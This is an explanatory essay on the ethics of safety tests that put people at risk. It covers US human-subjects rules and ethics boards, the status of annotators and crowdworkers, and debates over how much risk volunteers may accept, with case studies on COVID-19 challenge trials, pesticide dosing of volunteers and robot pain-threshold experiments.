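# Research ethics when safety tests expose people to harm

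## When does a safety test count as research on people?

Research ethics is the principles and rules on how investigators may treat the people they study. Most of it grew out of medicine, and it now also covers psychology, engineering and computing. Safety tests are an awkward case because a test meant to protect many people can hurt the few who take part, and sometimes that harm is what the investigators want to measure.

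Several kinds of safety work can expose people to harm. Engineers have pressed and struck volunteers to find the force at which contact with a robot becomes painful. Crash researchers have strapped people to sleds and stopped them abruptly to learn how much deceleration a body tolerates. Content moderators look at violent and abusive posts so that other users do not have to. Annotators, the workers who label or rate data and AI outputs, read similar material so that developers can train systems to recognise or avoid it. Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault. Human uplift studies measure how far access to an AI system changes what people can do, and some give novices tasks that resemble steps towards building a weapon. Experiments on AI manipulation expose participants to a system that tries to change what they believe or choose.

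Whether an outsider must approve such work before it starts depends mostly on whether the law classifies it as research and the person at risk as its subject. That classification is only loosely related to how dangerous the work is. A harmless questionnaire about sleep can require paperwork for a university committee, while a year of paid work reading descriptions of abuse can require none.

### Codes and principles

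The oldest of the modern codes, the Nuremberg Code, came out of the Nuremberg war crimes trials as a set of standards for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first requirement is the subject's voluntary consent, and it served as the prototype for many later codes. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in October 2024) covers medical research involving human participants and requires an ethics committee to approve a study before it starts. A robotics laboratory or an AI company can fairly object, however, that the association wrote the declaration for medicine.

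In the United States, the principles behind the law come from the Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In most research, it requires that subjects take part voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing a study's possible benefits while minimizing its possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits.

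The commission also cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that it is wrong to injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. But it pointed out that avoiding harm "requires learning what is harmful", which may itself put people at risk. It offered no formula for deciding when that risk is justified, and people still disagree about how much risk a volunteer may accept.

The commission drew the boundary of research with hospitals in mind. It defined practice as activity aimed solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client, and research as activity meant to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. Since a doctor may do both with the same patient, the commission added, as a precaution, that any activity with an element of research should undergo review. These definitions separate research from treatment, but they don't help separate research from paid work, a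 problem that seldom arose in medicine because staff and patients were easy to tell apart.

### What the Common Rule covers

Many US agencies have adopted the Common Rule (45 CFR 46 subpart A), the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Its text, in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition expressly includes development, testing and evaluation, so calling a study a test does not by itself take it outside the rule. But the word "designed" makes the study's purpose matter. If two teams take the same measurement in the same way, one to reach a general finding and the other to check whether a product is fit to ship, only the first is doing research.

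A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses them. A living individual is also a subject if the investigator obtains, uses or generates private information or biospecimens that can identify that person, even without any contact. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulations of the subject or the subject's surroundings. Interaction is any communication or interpersonal contact. Little contact is therefore needed, and whether someone is a subject depends mostly on whether the information is about them.

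HHS also deems some activities not to be research, including journalism, public health surveillance and operational activities that an agency authorises in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions. The last exclusion could matter when a government tests how an AI system could help an attacker.

A study poses minimal risk when the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort it is likely to cause are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This definition does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. Content moderators, for example, regularly see disturbing material that most people rarely encounter.

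### How an ethics board reaches a decision

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Under the Common Rule, HHS requires at least five members, including someone from a scientific field, someone from outside science and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review except to supply information. The board may invite experts, who do not vote.

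Suppose a university team wants to press a blunt probe against volunteers' forearms until they report pain. The board begins with the definitions, which this project plainly meets, and then asks whether the study is exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as solving puzzles against background noise, with adults who have agreed to take part, provided that the study also meets one of several conditions on privacy. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to leave a significant lasting effect. The investigator must also have no reason to expect that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The probe study does not qualify for this exemption because it causes pain.

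The board's chair or one or more experienced members may then review the study without a meeting if it poses no more than minimal risk and falls within a list of categories that HHS publishes. They can approve it or ask for changes but cannot reject it. Other studies go to a meeting attended by a majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, and must be approved by a majority of those present.

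At the meeting the members apply a fixed set of criteria. The team must have minimised risk through sound design, so a member might ask whether the study could use a lower maximum force or fewer volunteers and still answer its question. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge, though the board is not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. The choice of subjects must be equitable, which members may question if the volunteers are the professor's own students. The team must obtain and document informed consent, telling each person the purpose, procedures, duration and foreseeable risks, and that they may leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, the plan must also protect privacy and provide for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe. The criteria do not include stopping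 rules, which are conditions set in advance for ending an exposure or a whole study, but a board can insist on one.

The board approves the study, requires changes or turns it down. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the team respond. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one without it. After approval, the board reviews riskier work at least once a year while people are taking part, may send someone to observe it, and can suspend approval if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

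### Four people at risk

A test in which a robot strikes a volunteer clearly counts as research on people. The blow is a physical procedure, the measurement concerns the volunteer's body and pain, and the investigators want a figure that applies to other people too.

A novice in an uplift study is nearly as easy to classify. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who had never done hands-on laboratory biology to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The ten people were subjects because the data were their successes and failures, even though concern about the AI system prompted the study. The human-subjects board at Los Alamos National Laboratory approved the design before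 anyone enrolled, and the participants consented in writing. An uplift study in which people only typed answers might get lighter treatment because it would look much like a benign behavioural intervention. That exemption depends on harm to the participants, not on what they learn to do.

All ten Los Alamos novices were employees of the laboratory, so employees can be research subjects. When an employee rides a company's test sled, the ride meets the definition of research if the company's engineers want to learn how much deceleration people in general can tolerate. If they want to know only whether this year's harness holds, they can call it product testing, and the definition partly supports that. Either way, a private company that receives no federal money and has not committed to following the Common Rule usually does not have to submit the plan to a review board. This is perverse because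 an employee may find it harder to refuse than a stranger would. HHS tells boards to watch for subjects who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and the economically or educationally disadvantaged. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention employees.

The fourth case is an annotator who rates abusive text. A researcher interacts with the annotator, then collects and uses the ratings, often in work intended for publication. The material may be more distressing than anything in the other three cases. But each rating describes the text rather than the annotator, so on a strict reading the annotator is not a research subject.

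### Information about a worker, or only from one

Kaushik, Lipton and London give the fullest argument for the strict reading in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). Many annotators are crowdworkers, who take on short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some crowdworkers are clearly subjects, because researchers collect and analyse information about them. In one experiment, researchers paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid another group the same plus 15 cents for each question that fooled an AI model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the set-up had changed the workers' behaviour.

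Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who label data are members of the research team rather than research subjects. Researchers with small datasets often do the labelling themselves, and the classification of a task should depend on the task, not on who performs it. Researchers and crowdworkers who label data must therefore both be subjects or both be team members. They give three reasons for the second answer. Researchers who label their own data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. Their labels help to build an instrument for later study and are not themselves the evidence under study. And if supplying information to a project were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

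Ethics boards disagree about what counts as research on people. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, and guidance from Loyola University that any project counts if it publishes data and interacts with participants, directly or indirectly. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned a board's review or an exemption. Many of the rest would probably have qualified for an exemption. Kaushik and colleagues hold that a board must certify the exemption, although the regulation expressly requires board review for only some exempt studies.

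The case for including annotators in ethics review rests on its purpose, which is to protect people from harm. Reading abusive text can do an annotator the same harm whether the resulting data describe the text or the annotator. Researchers and crowdworkers do the same kind of task, but they don't necessarily run the same risk. A researcher chose the project, knows what is coming and can take a week off from it, while a crowdworker paid by the item may have none of these advantages.

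A rating of abuse also contains more information about the worker who gave it than a label for a verb does, because how offensive a sentence is depends partly on who reads it. Kaushik and colleagues concede something close to this about a project whose crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The workers may not have been research subjects, but the project also sorted their own messages by type of offensive language, and a later team could use the data to study how readily particular workers used such language.

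That possibility opens a loophole. One team collects data from crowdworkers, analyses only what the data show about language, and releases the dataset with anonymous worker codes. A second team, which never meets the workers, uses the codes to study differences between them. The two teams might not need review, though a single team doing both would. Researchers have already done something similar, using published question-answering datasets to train models to predict which worker wrote a given item. A single team could also avoid review by splitting its work into two protocols. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule's definition, so that collecting data about people for others to analyse would itself need approval. They also want boards to judge linked studies as a whole.

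The paper's amendment would still leave out annotators whose data is never used to study annotators themselves. For their protection, the paper relies on employment and workplace safety law. Its reading of the current definition is the better one, but it leaves annotators with only the protection that labour law provides.

### Labour law and the work no board has to see

Labour law and research ethics protect people in different ways. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Inspectors and courts enforce such duties largely after the fact. An employer does not have to justify a hazard to an independent committee beforehand, weigh it against the value of what the work will reveal, or let a worker drop an assigned task without consequence.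 Labour law does more to compensate people. Employees generally have a minimum wage and insurance for injuries at work, whereas the Common Rule requires only that subjects in riskier studies be told whether any compensation for injury is available. But these protections mostly cover employees, and platforms commonly hire crowdworkers as independent contractors. The Act's emphasis on physical harm also makes it better suited to sled tests than to work that involves reading abusive text.

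Mandatory ethics review does not cover every safety test on people. The Common Rule covers research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and institutions that have agreed to follow it. Makers of drugs and medical devices must follow similar rules from their regulator, and state or foreign law may add duties. Where none of these rules apply, a company may run an uplift study, a manipulation experiment or a robot impact trial with its own money and without ethics review. Internal testing that is not meant to produce general findings falls outside the rule's definition of research, wherever it takes place.

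Romero-Severson and colleagues note that studies without federal funding may not need ethics review, but recommend it anyway to establish that such work is legitimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes ethics-board compliance and informed consent among its 33 guidelines, with checks that participants have understood what they agreed to. It also calls for researchers to report harms in every group. However, its guideline on stopping rules is mainly about data quality. It lists warning signs such as slow enrolment, high dropout and duplicate responses, but not distress. All these recommendations are voluntary, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

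There is a little evidence on how researchers in the field experience ethics review. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far each of twelve barriers had kept them from doing research with people. Lack of time averaged 2.6, the highest rating, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Ethics compliance was near the bottom, at about 1.0. Technical researchers rated it 1.6, while sociotechnical researchers, who do far more studies with people, rated it 0.67. This suggests that part of the burden comes from unfamiliarity.

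The average could be low even if review works badly, because researchers who never propose risky studies have little trouble with a board, and those whose employers have no board have nothing to comply with. The interviews point to the second situation. Three interviewees, one in industry and two at non-profits, informed the finding that organisations of these kinds lack formal ethics review and that this holds back studies with people, especially high-risk ones. One of them, a manager at a non-profit, works around the problem by funding student fellowships at universities, which have boards. It is unclear how common the problem is inside AI companies, since only seven of the 93 survey respondents worked in industry.

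## How much risk may volunteers accept for other people's safety?

The Common Rule requires an ethics board to find a study's risks reasonable in relation to its benefits, but it sets no maximum risk for competent adults who consent. Bioethicists disagree about whether there should be one. They mostly debate net risk, meaning risk that isn't offset by a possible benefit to the volunteer. Nearly all the risk in a safety test on healthy people is net risk, because being struck by a robot arm, for example, doesn't improve their health.

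The usual argument for such tests is that researchers may expose volunteers to risk if the knowledge would prevent serious harm to other people, no safer method would yield it, the researchers have reduced the risk as far as the research question allows, and the volunteers are competent adults who understand the risk and accept it. Any of these conditions can fail in a particular study. Even when all four hold, exposing the volunteers may still be wrong, because there may be risks that nobody should impose on a willing person.

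### Testing the premises

Researchers can often estimate fairly well how likely a volunteer is to be hurt, but they can only guess how many people the results will help. In *Limits to research risks*, Miller and Joffe imagine a study in which surgeons remove a kidney or part of a liver from a healthy volunteer so that researchers can learn how to keep organs viable for longer outside the body. The researchers then discard the organ. The surgery is as dangerous as ordinary living donation, and the findings might eventually help many patients. Miller and Joffe still doubt that any such study could justify the operation, because an ordinary donation very probably saves or improves a life, whereas a single experiment may find nothing, or something nobody ever uses.

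The value of a study can also change within months. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* describes a proposed human challenge trial in which researchers would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. An ethics panel had doubts about the trial, partly because it might add little to the many other Zika studies under way, and partly because the risks to participants and third parties were uncertain. Within a year, outbreaks had become so few and unpredictable that an ordinary vaccine trial looked extremely difficult, which strengthened the case for deliberate infection.

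*Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* gives a reason why a study's social value matters even if the volunteer is content. If a study is useless, the only reason to enrol is money, and the researchers are inviting people to risk their bodies purely as a means of making money. If the study is useful, volunteers can take part mainly for its results, even if they also accept pay, and the researchers foresee the risk without intending it. This reasoning fits a drug trial, where side effects are unwelcome, better than a test of pain thresholds, where researchers must cause pain to get a measurement.

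The claim that no safer method exists often means only that no safer method is as precise. Resnik and Portier (2005), in *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects*, point out that researchers could measure pesticide in farm workers' blood before they enter a sprayed field and several times after they leave it. This would add few risks, since the workers enter the field anyway. But they are also exposed to other chemicals and differ in diet and smoking, so the results would be harder to interpret than those of a controlled dose. Whether the added precision justifies deliberately exposing people is a question of values, and the scientists who want the data are not especially well placed to answer it.

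Researchers can reduce risk by measuring a milder effect. In early drug trials, they commonly raise the dose to find the highest that people can tolerate. Resnik and Portier note that a pesticide study can stop as soon as researchers detect any defined effect, such as a chemical change in the blood or slight nausea. But a study with too few participants, or too low a dose, to answer its question still exposes people to risk without producing a useful result.

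Consent is only as good as the volunteer's understanding of the risk. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* draws on interviews with 178 people who had joined early drug trials. Those who thought their own risk differed from the risk of trials in general typically thought it was lower. Some may have been right, because experienced volunteers can choose which trials to join. But a review board can't assume that people who sign a consent form think its warnings apply to them.

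### Is there a ceiling?

Shaw (2014), in *The right to participate in high-risk research*, concludes that a review board should never reject a study as too risky, and should only make sure that volunteers get a full explanation of the risks and any benefits. According to Rozynska's summary, Shaw finds it absurd to let people pursue dangerous sports, which have little social value, while forbidding them to take large risks for science and other people. *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) defends a less permissive view, which sets no upper limit on risk but requires the value of the information to outweigh it. Miller and Joffe also think that any limit fixed in advance would be arbitrary, but they are much more cautious in practice because they have doubts about the benefits.

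In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) imagine a study in which ten adults each have a 50% chance of dying. The study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong, mainly because of the risk to the ten participants.

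Someone who rejects a ceiling can reply that the margin by which benefits must outweigh risks should grow with the risk. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, by Williams and colleagues. In the riskiest studies, the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm must be at least 1,000x² to 1, where x is the volunteer's risk divided by 1%. The required ratio is therefore 100,000 to 1 at a 10% risk of death and 2.5 million to 1 at 50%. The imaginary study, with five expected deaths, would have to save 12.5 million lives on average. Because its chance of success is 1 in 10,000, a success would have to save 125 billion people, so the scheme rejects the study without any ceiling. However, the scheme's numbers are fairly arbitrary, and Williams and colleagues put them forward only to encourage discussion.

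Segal and Wendler agree with this answer but not with the reason for it, because they think the limit comes from consent itself. When people consent to an act, they make it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise wrong them. On one version of Segal and Wendler's view, people have this power only over the kinds of act where having it serves their interests. People make mistakes, and they would almost never gain from being able to authorise others to enslave them or play Russian roulette on them, so they are better off without such powers. The same reasoning rules out a 50% chance of death for the sake of research. A second version, based on respect for people's interests as well as their choices, leads to a similar limit, though neither version gives a numerical threshold.

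Segal and Wendler argue that dangerous sports are different because a climber may have no safer way to get what climbing offers, while people who want to help others usually have many safer ways to do so. The argument is weakest for the rare volunteer who values a particular dangerous study as much as a climber values a mountain. They admit that such people may exist, but would keep the limit on risk because dropping it would disrespect many other volunteers.

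Other writers look for a numerical limit by comparing research with dangerous service that society already accepts. The philosopher Alex John London, whose principle Miller and Joffe discuss, would cap net risk at the level found in approved activities that resemble research. These activities must aim to help others, involve one party acting on another's behalf, and have some public oversight. London mentions firefighters and paramedics. Resnik, as Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe, settled on a maximum 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Rid and Wendler hold that a board should reject a study whose combined net risks clearly exceed the general limit, but this does not settle what that limit is.

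The amount of risk that seems acceptable depends heavily on which activity research is compared with. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite about 3.4 firefighter deaths per 100,000 fires. At that rate, Resnik's standard allows nearly 300 times as much risk as attending one fire, though it covers disability as well as death, and a firefighter attends many fires. Miller and Joffe object that a society may tolerate risks that it should not, so a comparison helps only if the accepted activity is justified. Even so, a comparison at least keeps researchers from treating volunteers worse than society treats others who take risks for strangers, and anyone who wants a different standard for research has to explain why.

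The lowest proposed limits on risk are based on concern for public trust. Miller and Joffe recall the outcry after Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial, Ellen Roche died in an asthma experiment, and several healthy volunteers had severe immune reactions in a British drug trial. To protect public trust, some writers conclude that research should carry no more than minimal risk. Segal and Wendler object that this view could make a dangerous study acceptable if researchers kept it secret or ran it while the public was distracted by a war. Miller and Joffe avoid the objection by treating trust only as an additional, practical reason for caution.

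It is also unclear how much risk the public will tolerate. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report surveys by Grimwade and colleagues in which UK citizens were less willing than experts to let people enter risky challenge trials. But *Exploring the acceptability of controlled human infection with SARSCoV2*, a UK consultation about deliberate COVID-19 infection, found people largely positive, and no one in the discussions said that researchers should not do it. This evidence gives only weak support for a limit as low as minimal risk.

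### Researchers who serve as subjects

Few official documents set a limit for consenting adults. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences holds that some risks are unjustifiable however valuable the study, but does not say which. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments in which there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

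According to Miller and Joffe, the exception alluded to Walter Reed's yellow fever studies in Cuba around 1900. To learn how the disease spread, Reed's team exposed volunteers to mosquitoes and injected them with patients' blood. Yellow fever then killed an estimated 10–60% of those who caught it. Several of the 33 volunteers, including members of the team, fell ill, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died.

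The exception makes some sense. Researchers who expose themselves understand the danger better than most volunteers could, and they show that they believe their own assurances. The best-known example from safety research is John Stapp, the US Air Force doctor who rode his own deceleration sleds. A researcher who acts alone also imposes the risk on nobody else. But the Code's wording covers experiments in which physicians *also* serve, so it might allow other people to face a likely death because a doctor faces it beside them, even though the doctor's presence doesn't lower their risk. The doctor may also gain a scientific reputation from the results, and junior colleagues may find it harder to refuse once a superior has volunteered. A board can take self-experimentation as evidence of sincerity, but it still has to judge the risk to everyone else.

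### Deliberate infection with COVID-19

In an ordinary phase 3 vaccine trial, researchers give several thousand people either a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease in daily life. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed replacing that stage with a challenge trial of about 100 volunteers. Researchers would vaccinate some of them, give the others a placebo, expose everyone to the virus and compare the groups. A separate study would look for side effects in at least 3,000 vaccinated people who were not deliberately infected. Eyal and colleagues thought this might make a vaccine available months earlier and save many thousands of lives.

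They also argued that the net risk to volunteers could be low or even negative. The trial would accept only healthy people aged 20 to 45, and the vaccine might protect some of them. It would recruit in places where the virus was spreading fast, so that many volunteers would probably have caught it anyway. The researchers would monitor volunteers closely and guarantee excellent care even if hospital resources ran short, and better treatments might arrive in time.

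Part of this argument is weaker if the trial succeeds. The sooner a vaccine arrives, the more volunteers could have avoided infection by waiting for it, which makes the added risk greater. Recruiting people because they live in dangerous places also puts more of the burden on those the pandemic has already hit hardest, which is hard to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice. The infection's long-term effects were also unknown in early 2020.

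*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such study, which took place in London with UK government funding. A specialist ethics committee reviewed the plan, and an independent board monitored safety. Of 26,937 people who registered interest online, the team assessed 187 for eligibility and gave the virus to 36, all aged 18 to 29. The team excluded people with relevant medical problems, abnormal blood tests or a high calculated risk from COVID-19, as well as anyone known to have had the infection or a vaccine.

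The team used a form of stepped severity, although every volunteer received the same dose. In an earlier version of the paper, Killingley and colleagues explain that they began with a tenth of the starting dose that a World Health Organization advisory group had recommended. They would have raised the dose if too few people had become infected. They exposed three volunteers first, then seven more, and gave those who became infected the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution. After a safety review, the team stopped giving the drug and again exposed three people first, followed by groups of seven, seven and nine. The team would have given antibodies to anyone with warning signs such as a persistent fever or low blood oxygen, but nobody needed them.

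Two volunteers had developed antibodies before they received the virus. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected, which met the target of 50–70%, so the researchers did not raise the dose. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and none had a serious adverse event. Fifteen had a reduced or distorted sense of smell. Five still reported some disturbance after 180 days, although tests found an impairment in only one of them.

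These results provide little evidence about rare harms. If each infection had a chance p of causing a serious event, the chance of seeing none in 18 infections would be (1 − p)¹⁸, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 15%. Earlier challenge trials give some further reassurance. A review that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite covered 276 of these trials, with more than 15,000 participants, and found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths. By the same calculation, the average risk of death was probably below 1 in 5,000, but that average is a poor guide to the risk from a new disease.

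The expected benefit had also changed by the time the study began. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, volunteers entered between March and July 2021. By then the UK was vaccinating its population, and the team turned away 217 people because they had been vaccinated. The study did not test a vaccine, so it could not provide the benefit on which Eyal and colleagues had mainly based their argument. It found that people without symptoms could carry large amounts of virus, and its modelling suggested that rapid tests twice a week would detect most infections before people had produced most of their live virus. Such findings can justify a small risk, but hardly one as large as people feared in early 2020.

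### A challenge volunteer and a kidney donor

Living kidney donation is a common benchmark for challenge trials. Segal and Wendler put a donor's risk of death at 3 to 6 in 10,000. In 2021 the charity 1Day Sooner estimated the risk to a healthy COVID-19 challenge volunteer at about 1 in 10,000, according to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues. On these figures, the donor's risk is three to six times the volunteer's, and the expected number of deaths among 36 infected volunteers would be 0.0036.

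The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the volunteer's risk. Some early critics put it at 0.03%, the same as the lower figure for donors. Eyal and Wendler's 2025 estimate, made after the virus had become far less lethal per infection, was 1 in 537,634, which makes the donor's risk about 160 to 320 times the volunteer's. Such estimates usually start from the death rate among infected people of a similar age, so they may overstate the risk in a trial that screens and monitors its volunteers.

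Even an exact ratio would not show that a challenge trial was permissible, because it leaves out benefits and harms other than death, such as a donor's certain loss of a kidney or a volunteer's possible loss of smell. A donor's kidney goes to someone who needs it, while a volunteer makes a small contribution to findings that may help nobody. Segal and Wendler use the same benchmark to defend kidney biopsies for research, but the top of their range for biopsy deaths (0.0125–0.3%) is five times their highest figure for donors. They note that the biopsy figures come from people with kidney disease, and that healthy volunteers may be safer.

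### Swallowing pesticide to change a safety limit

The COVID-19 volunteers took a risk so that other people might be safer. In a dispute over pesticides in the United States, companies exposed volunteers to the chemicals, hoping the government would set less strict limits for everyone else.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its limits on the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals. Resnik and Portier explain that it usually divided that dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added another factor of 10 to protect children, unless data supported a smaller one. If rats showed no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the added factor would lower the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A company that could show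 that people were no more sensitive than rats might persuade the EPA to drop the factor for differences between animals and people, which would bring the limit back to 0.1.

The EPA received 20 human dosing studies from companies between 1996 and 2004. In one experiment, 47 people drank orange juice containing the insecticide aldicarb. In a study for Dow AgroSciences, college-age volunteers each received $460 to swallow a pill of chlorpyrifos, a roach poison. Managers at Novartis took the insecticide diazinon themselves, but their example carries little moral weight because they worked for the company that wanted the result.

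After a campaign group publicised some of these experiments in 1998, the EPA stopped accepting such data and asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, for guidance. The council concluded in 2004 that such studies could go ahead only if they met strict scientific and ethical standards and offered a public health or environmental benefit. Environmental and public health groups wanted a complete ban.

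Resnik and Portier defend some studies that deliberately dose people with pesticides, provided that researchers expect the knowledge to promote human health, have no other reasonable way to obtain it, expect no serious or irreversible harm, and have safeguards in place. Such a study might show that the tenfold safety margin applied to animal results is too small and lead to a stricter limit. But since researchers can study a widely used pesticide in people who already work with it, Resnik and Portier consider deliberate dosing necessary only for products that are new or rarely used. By that test, a common insecticide such as chlorpyrifos would be a poor candidate.

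Another problem is that a company gains when its study finds no effect, and a small study is more likely to find none. If 50 people take a dose and nobody reacts, then by the calculation used for the COVID-19 volunteers, up to about 6% of similar people might still react. The subjects are also healthy adults, so their results reveal little about children. If the EPA then relaxes the limit, the maker profits and food may become cheaper, but people who never volunteered bear the extra exposure.

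Such a study can still have value, because a limit may be stricter than necessary to protect health. Its value depends on what would happen after each possible result. If the company would submit only results that supported loosening the limit, the study is closer to lobbying than to public health research. Resnik and Portier want studies large enough to detect a need for stricter limits, prompt publication of all submitted data, and measures to stop companies suppressing unwelcome findings.

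According to PEER (2011), a group critical of the EPA, Congress eventually used the agency's 2006 appropriations act to order it to write rules for intentional dosing studies. The final rule from the EPA (2006) took effect that April. It covers new studies intended for submission under the pesticide laws, banning those that deliberately expose children or pregnant or nursing women and extending the Common Rule to those that deliberately expose other adults. It also created the Human Studies Review Board, a panel of independent ethicists and scientists that advises the EPA on proposals for new research and on completed dosing studies. The EPA (2013) later amended the rule to require the agency and the board to consider additional factors from the National Research Council's report.

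The EPA's rule for pesticide studies covers privately funded research because companies need the EPA to accept their data. The Common Rule alone would not cover most of this research. An ordinary ethics board reviews the plan, and then the Human Studies Review Board, whose members the company does not choose, gives a second opinion. The EPA does not have to follow the Review Board's advice. The Common Rule sets no limit on the risk that consenting adults may accept, so extending it to pesticide studies did not create one.

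## How hard may a robot hit a volunteer?

Engineers have used volunteers to set limits on how hard a robot may press or strike the people who work beside it, much as the pesticide studies gave regulators evidence for a limit on what people may swallow. Most industrial robots could injure someone badly, so factories usually keep them behind fences. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also developed collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people and typically have light arms and rounded edges. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that people move unpredictably, so even careful planning leaves some chance of contact. A robot that works near people therefore needs a limit on the force of any contact.

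### Clamping and impact

The limit depends on whether the person can move away. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table. In an impact, or transient contact, it strikes a part that can recoil. People generally tolerate more force when it lasts only a moment.

Some accidents fit neither description well. For example, a robot may strike a hand resting on a table. The blow is fast, but the hand cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's technical specification on cobots, does not explicitly treat this case. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) adds that the specification's definitions of contact conflict with each other. Two assessors could therefore classify the same collision differently and apply different limits.

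### From literature estimates to an international standard

The research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose members insure people against accidents at work, produced the first limits without experiments designed for the purpose. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the institute searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external force, and used the results to derive reference limits for impact, clamping and pressure. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* also mentions "random laboratory tests" as a source of the older values. The insurers issued their recommendations in 2009.

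ISO/TS 15066, which ISO published in 2016, combined estimates of this kind with new pressure measurements from the University of Mainz. According to Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, most of the specification's limits were provisional because the committee lacked a complete set of verified ones.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved most of the specification's requirements into the standard's second part. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), explains that the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

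*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes another change, which made limiting power and force, one of the methods for protecting people who work near a robot, part of the standard's binding text. The table of limits for the body, however, is in an annex that ISO labels informative, meaning that it offers guidance. Zanella and colleagues found that the revision left the limits themselves unchanged. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists an ISO project on biomechanical thresholds that began on 23 June 2025 and whose result will replace the 2016 specification.

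### The Mainz pressure study

Animal tissue and dummies can't report pain, so researchers need volunteers to find a pain threshold. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises a study that the University of Mainz completed in 2014. The 100 healthy volunteers were aged 18 to 66. Fifty-seven were men, and 40 were metal workers, who are likely to meet robots at work. Including metal workers fits the Belmont principle of justice better than testing only students would have.

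The researchers fixed each body part in place and pressed a small, square probe with rounded edges against it, using an algometer, a device that records the force applied. The force rose steadily. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that volunteers pressed a button at their pain threshold, the point at which pressure first became painful. The team tested 29 sites on the body in three rounds.

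Thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms, but the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102 N. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

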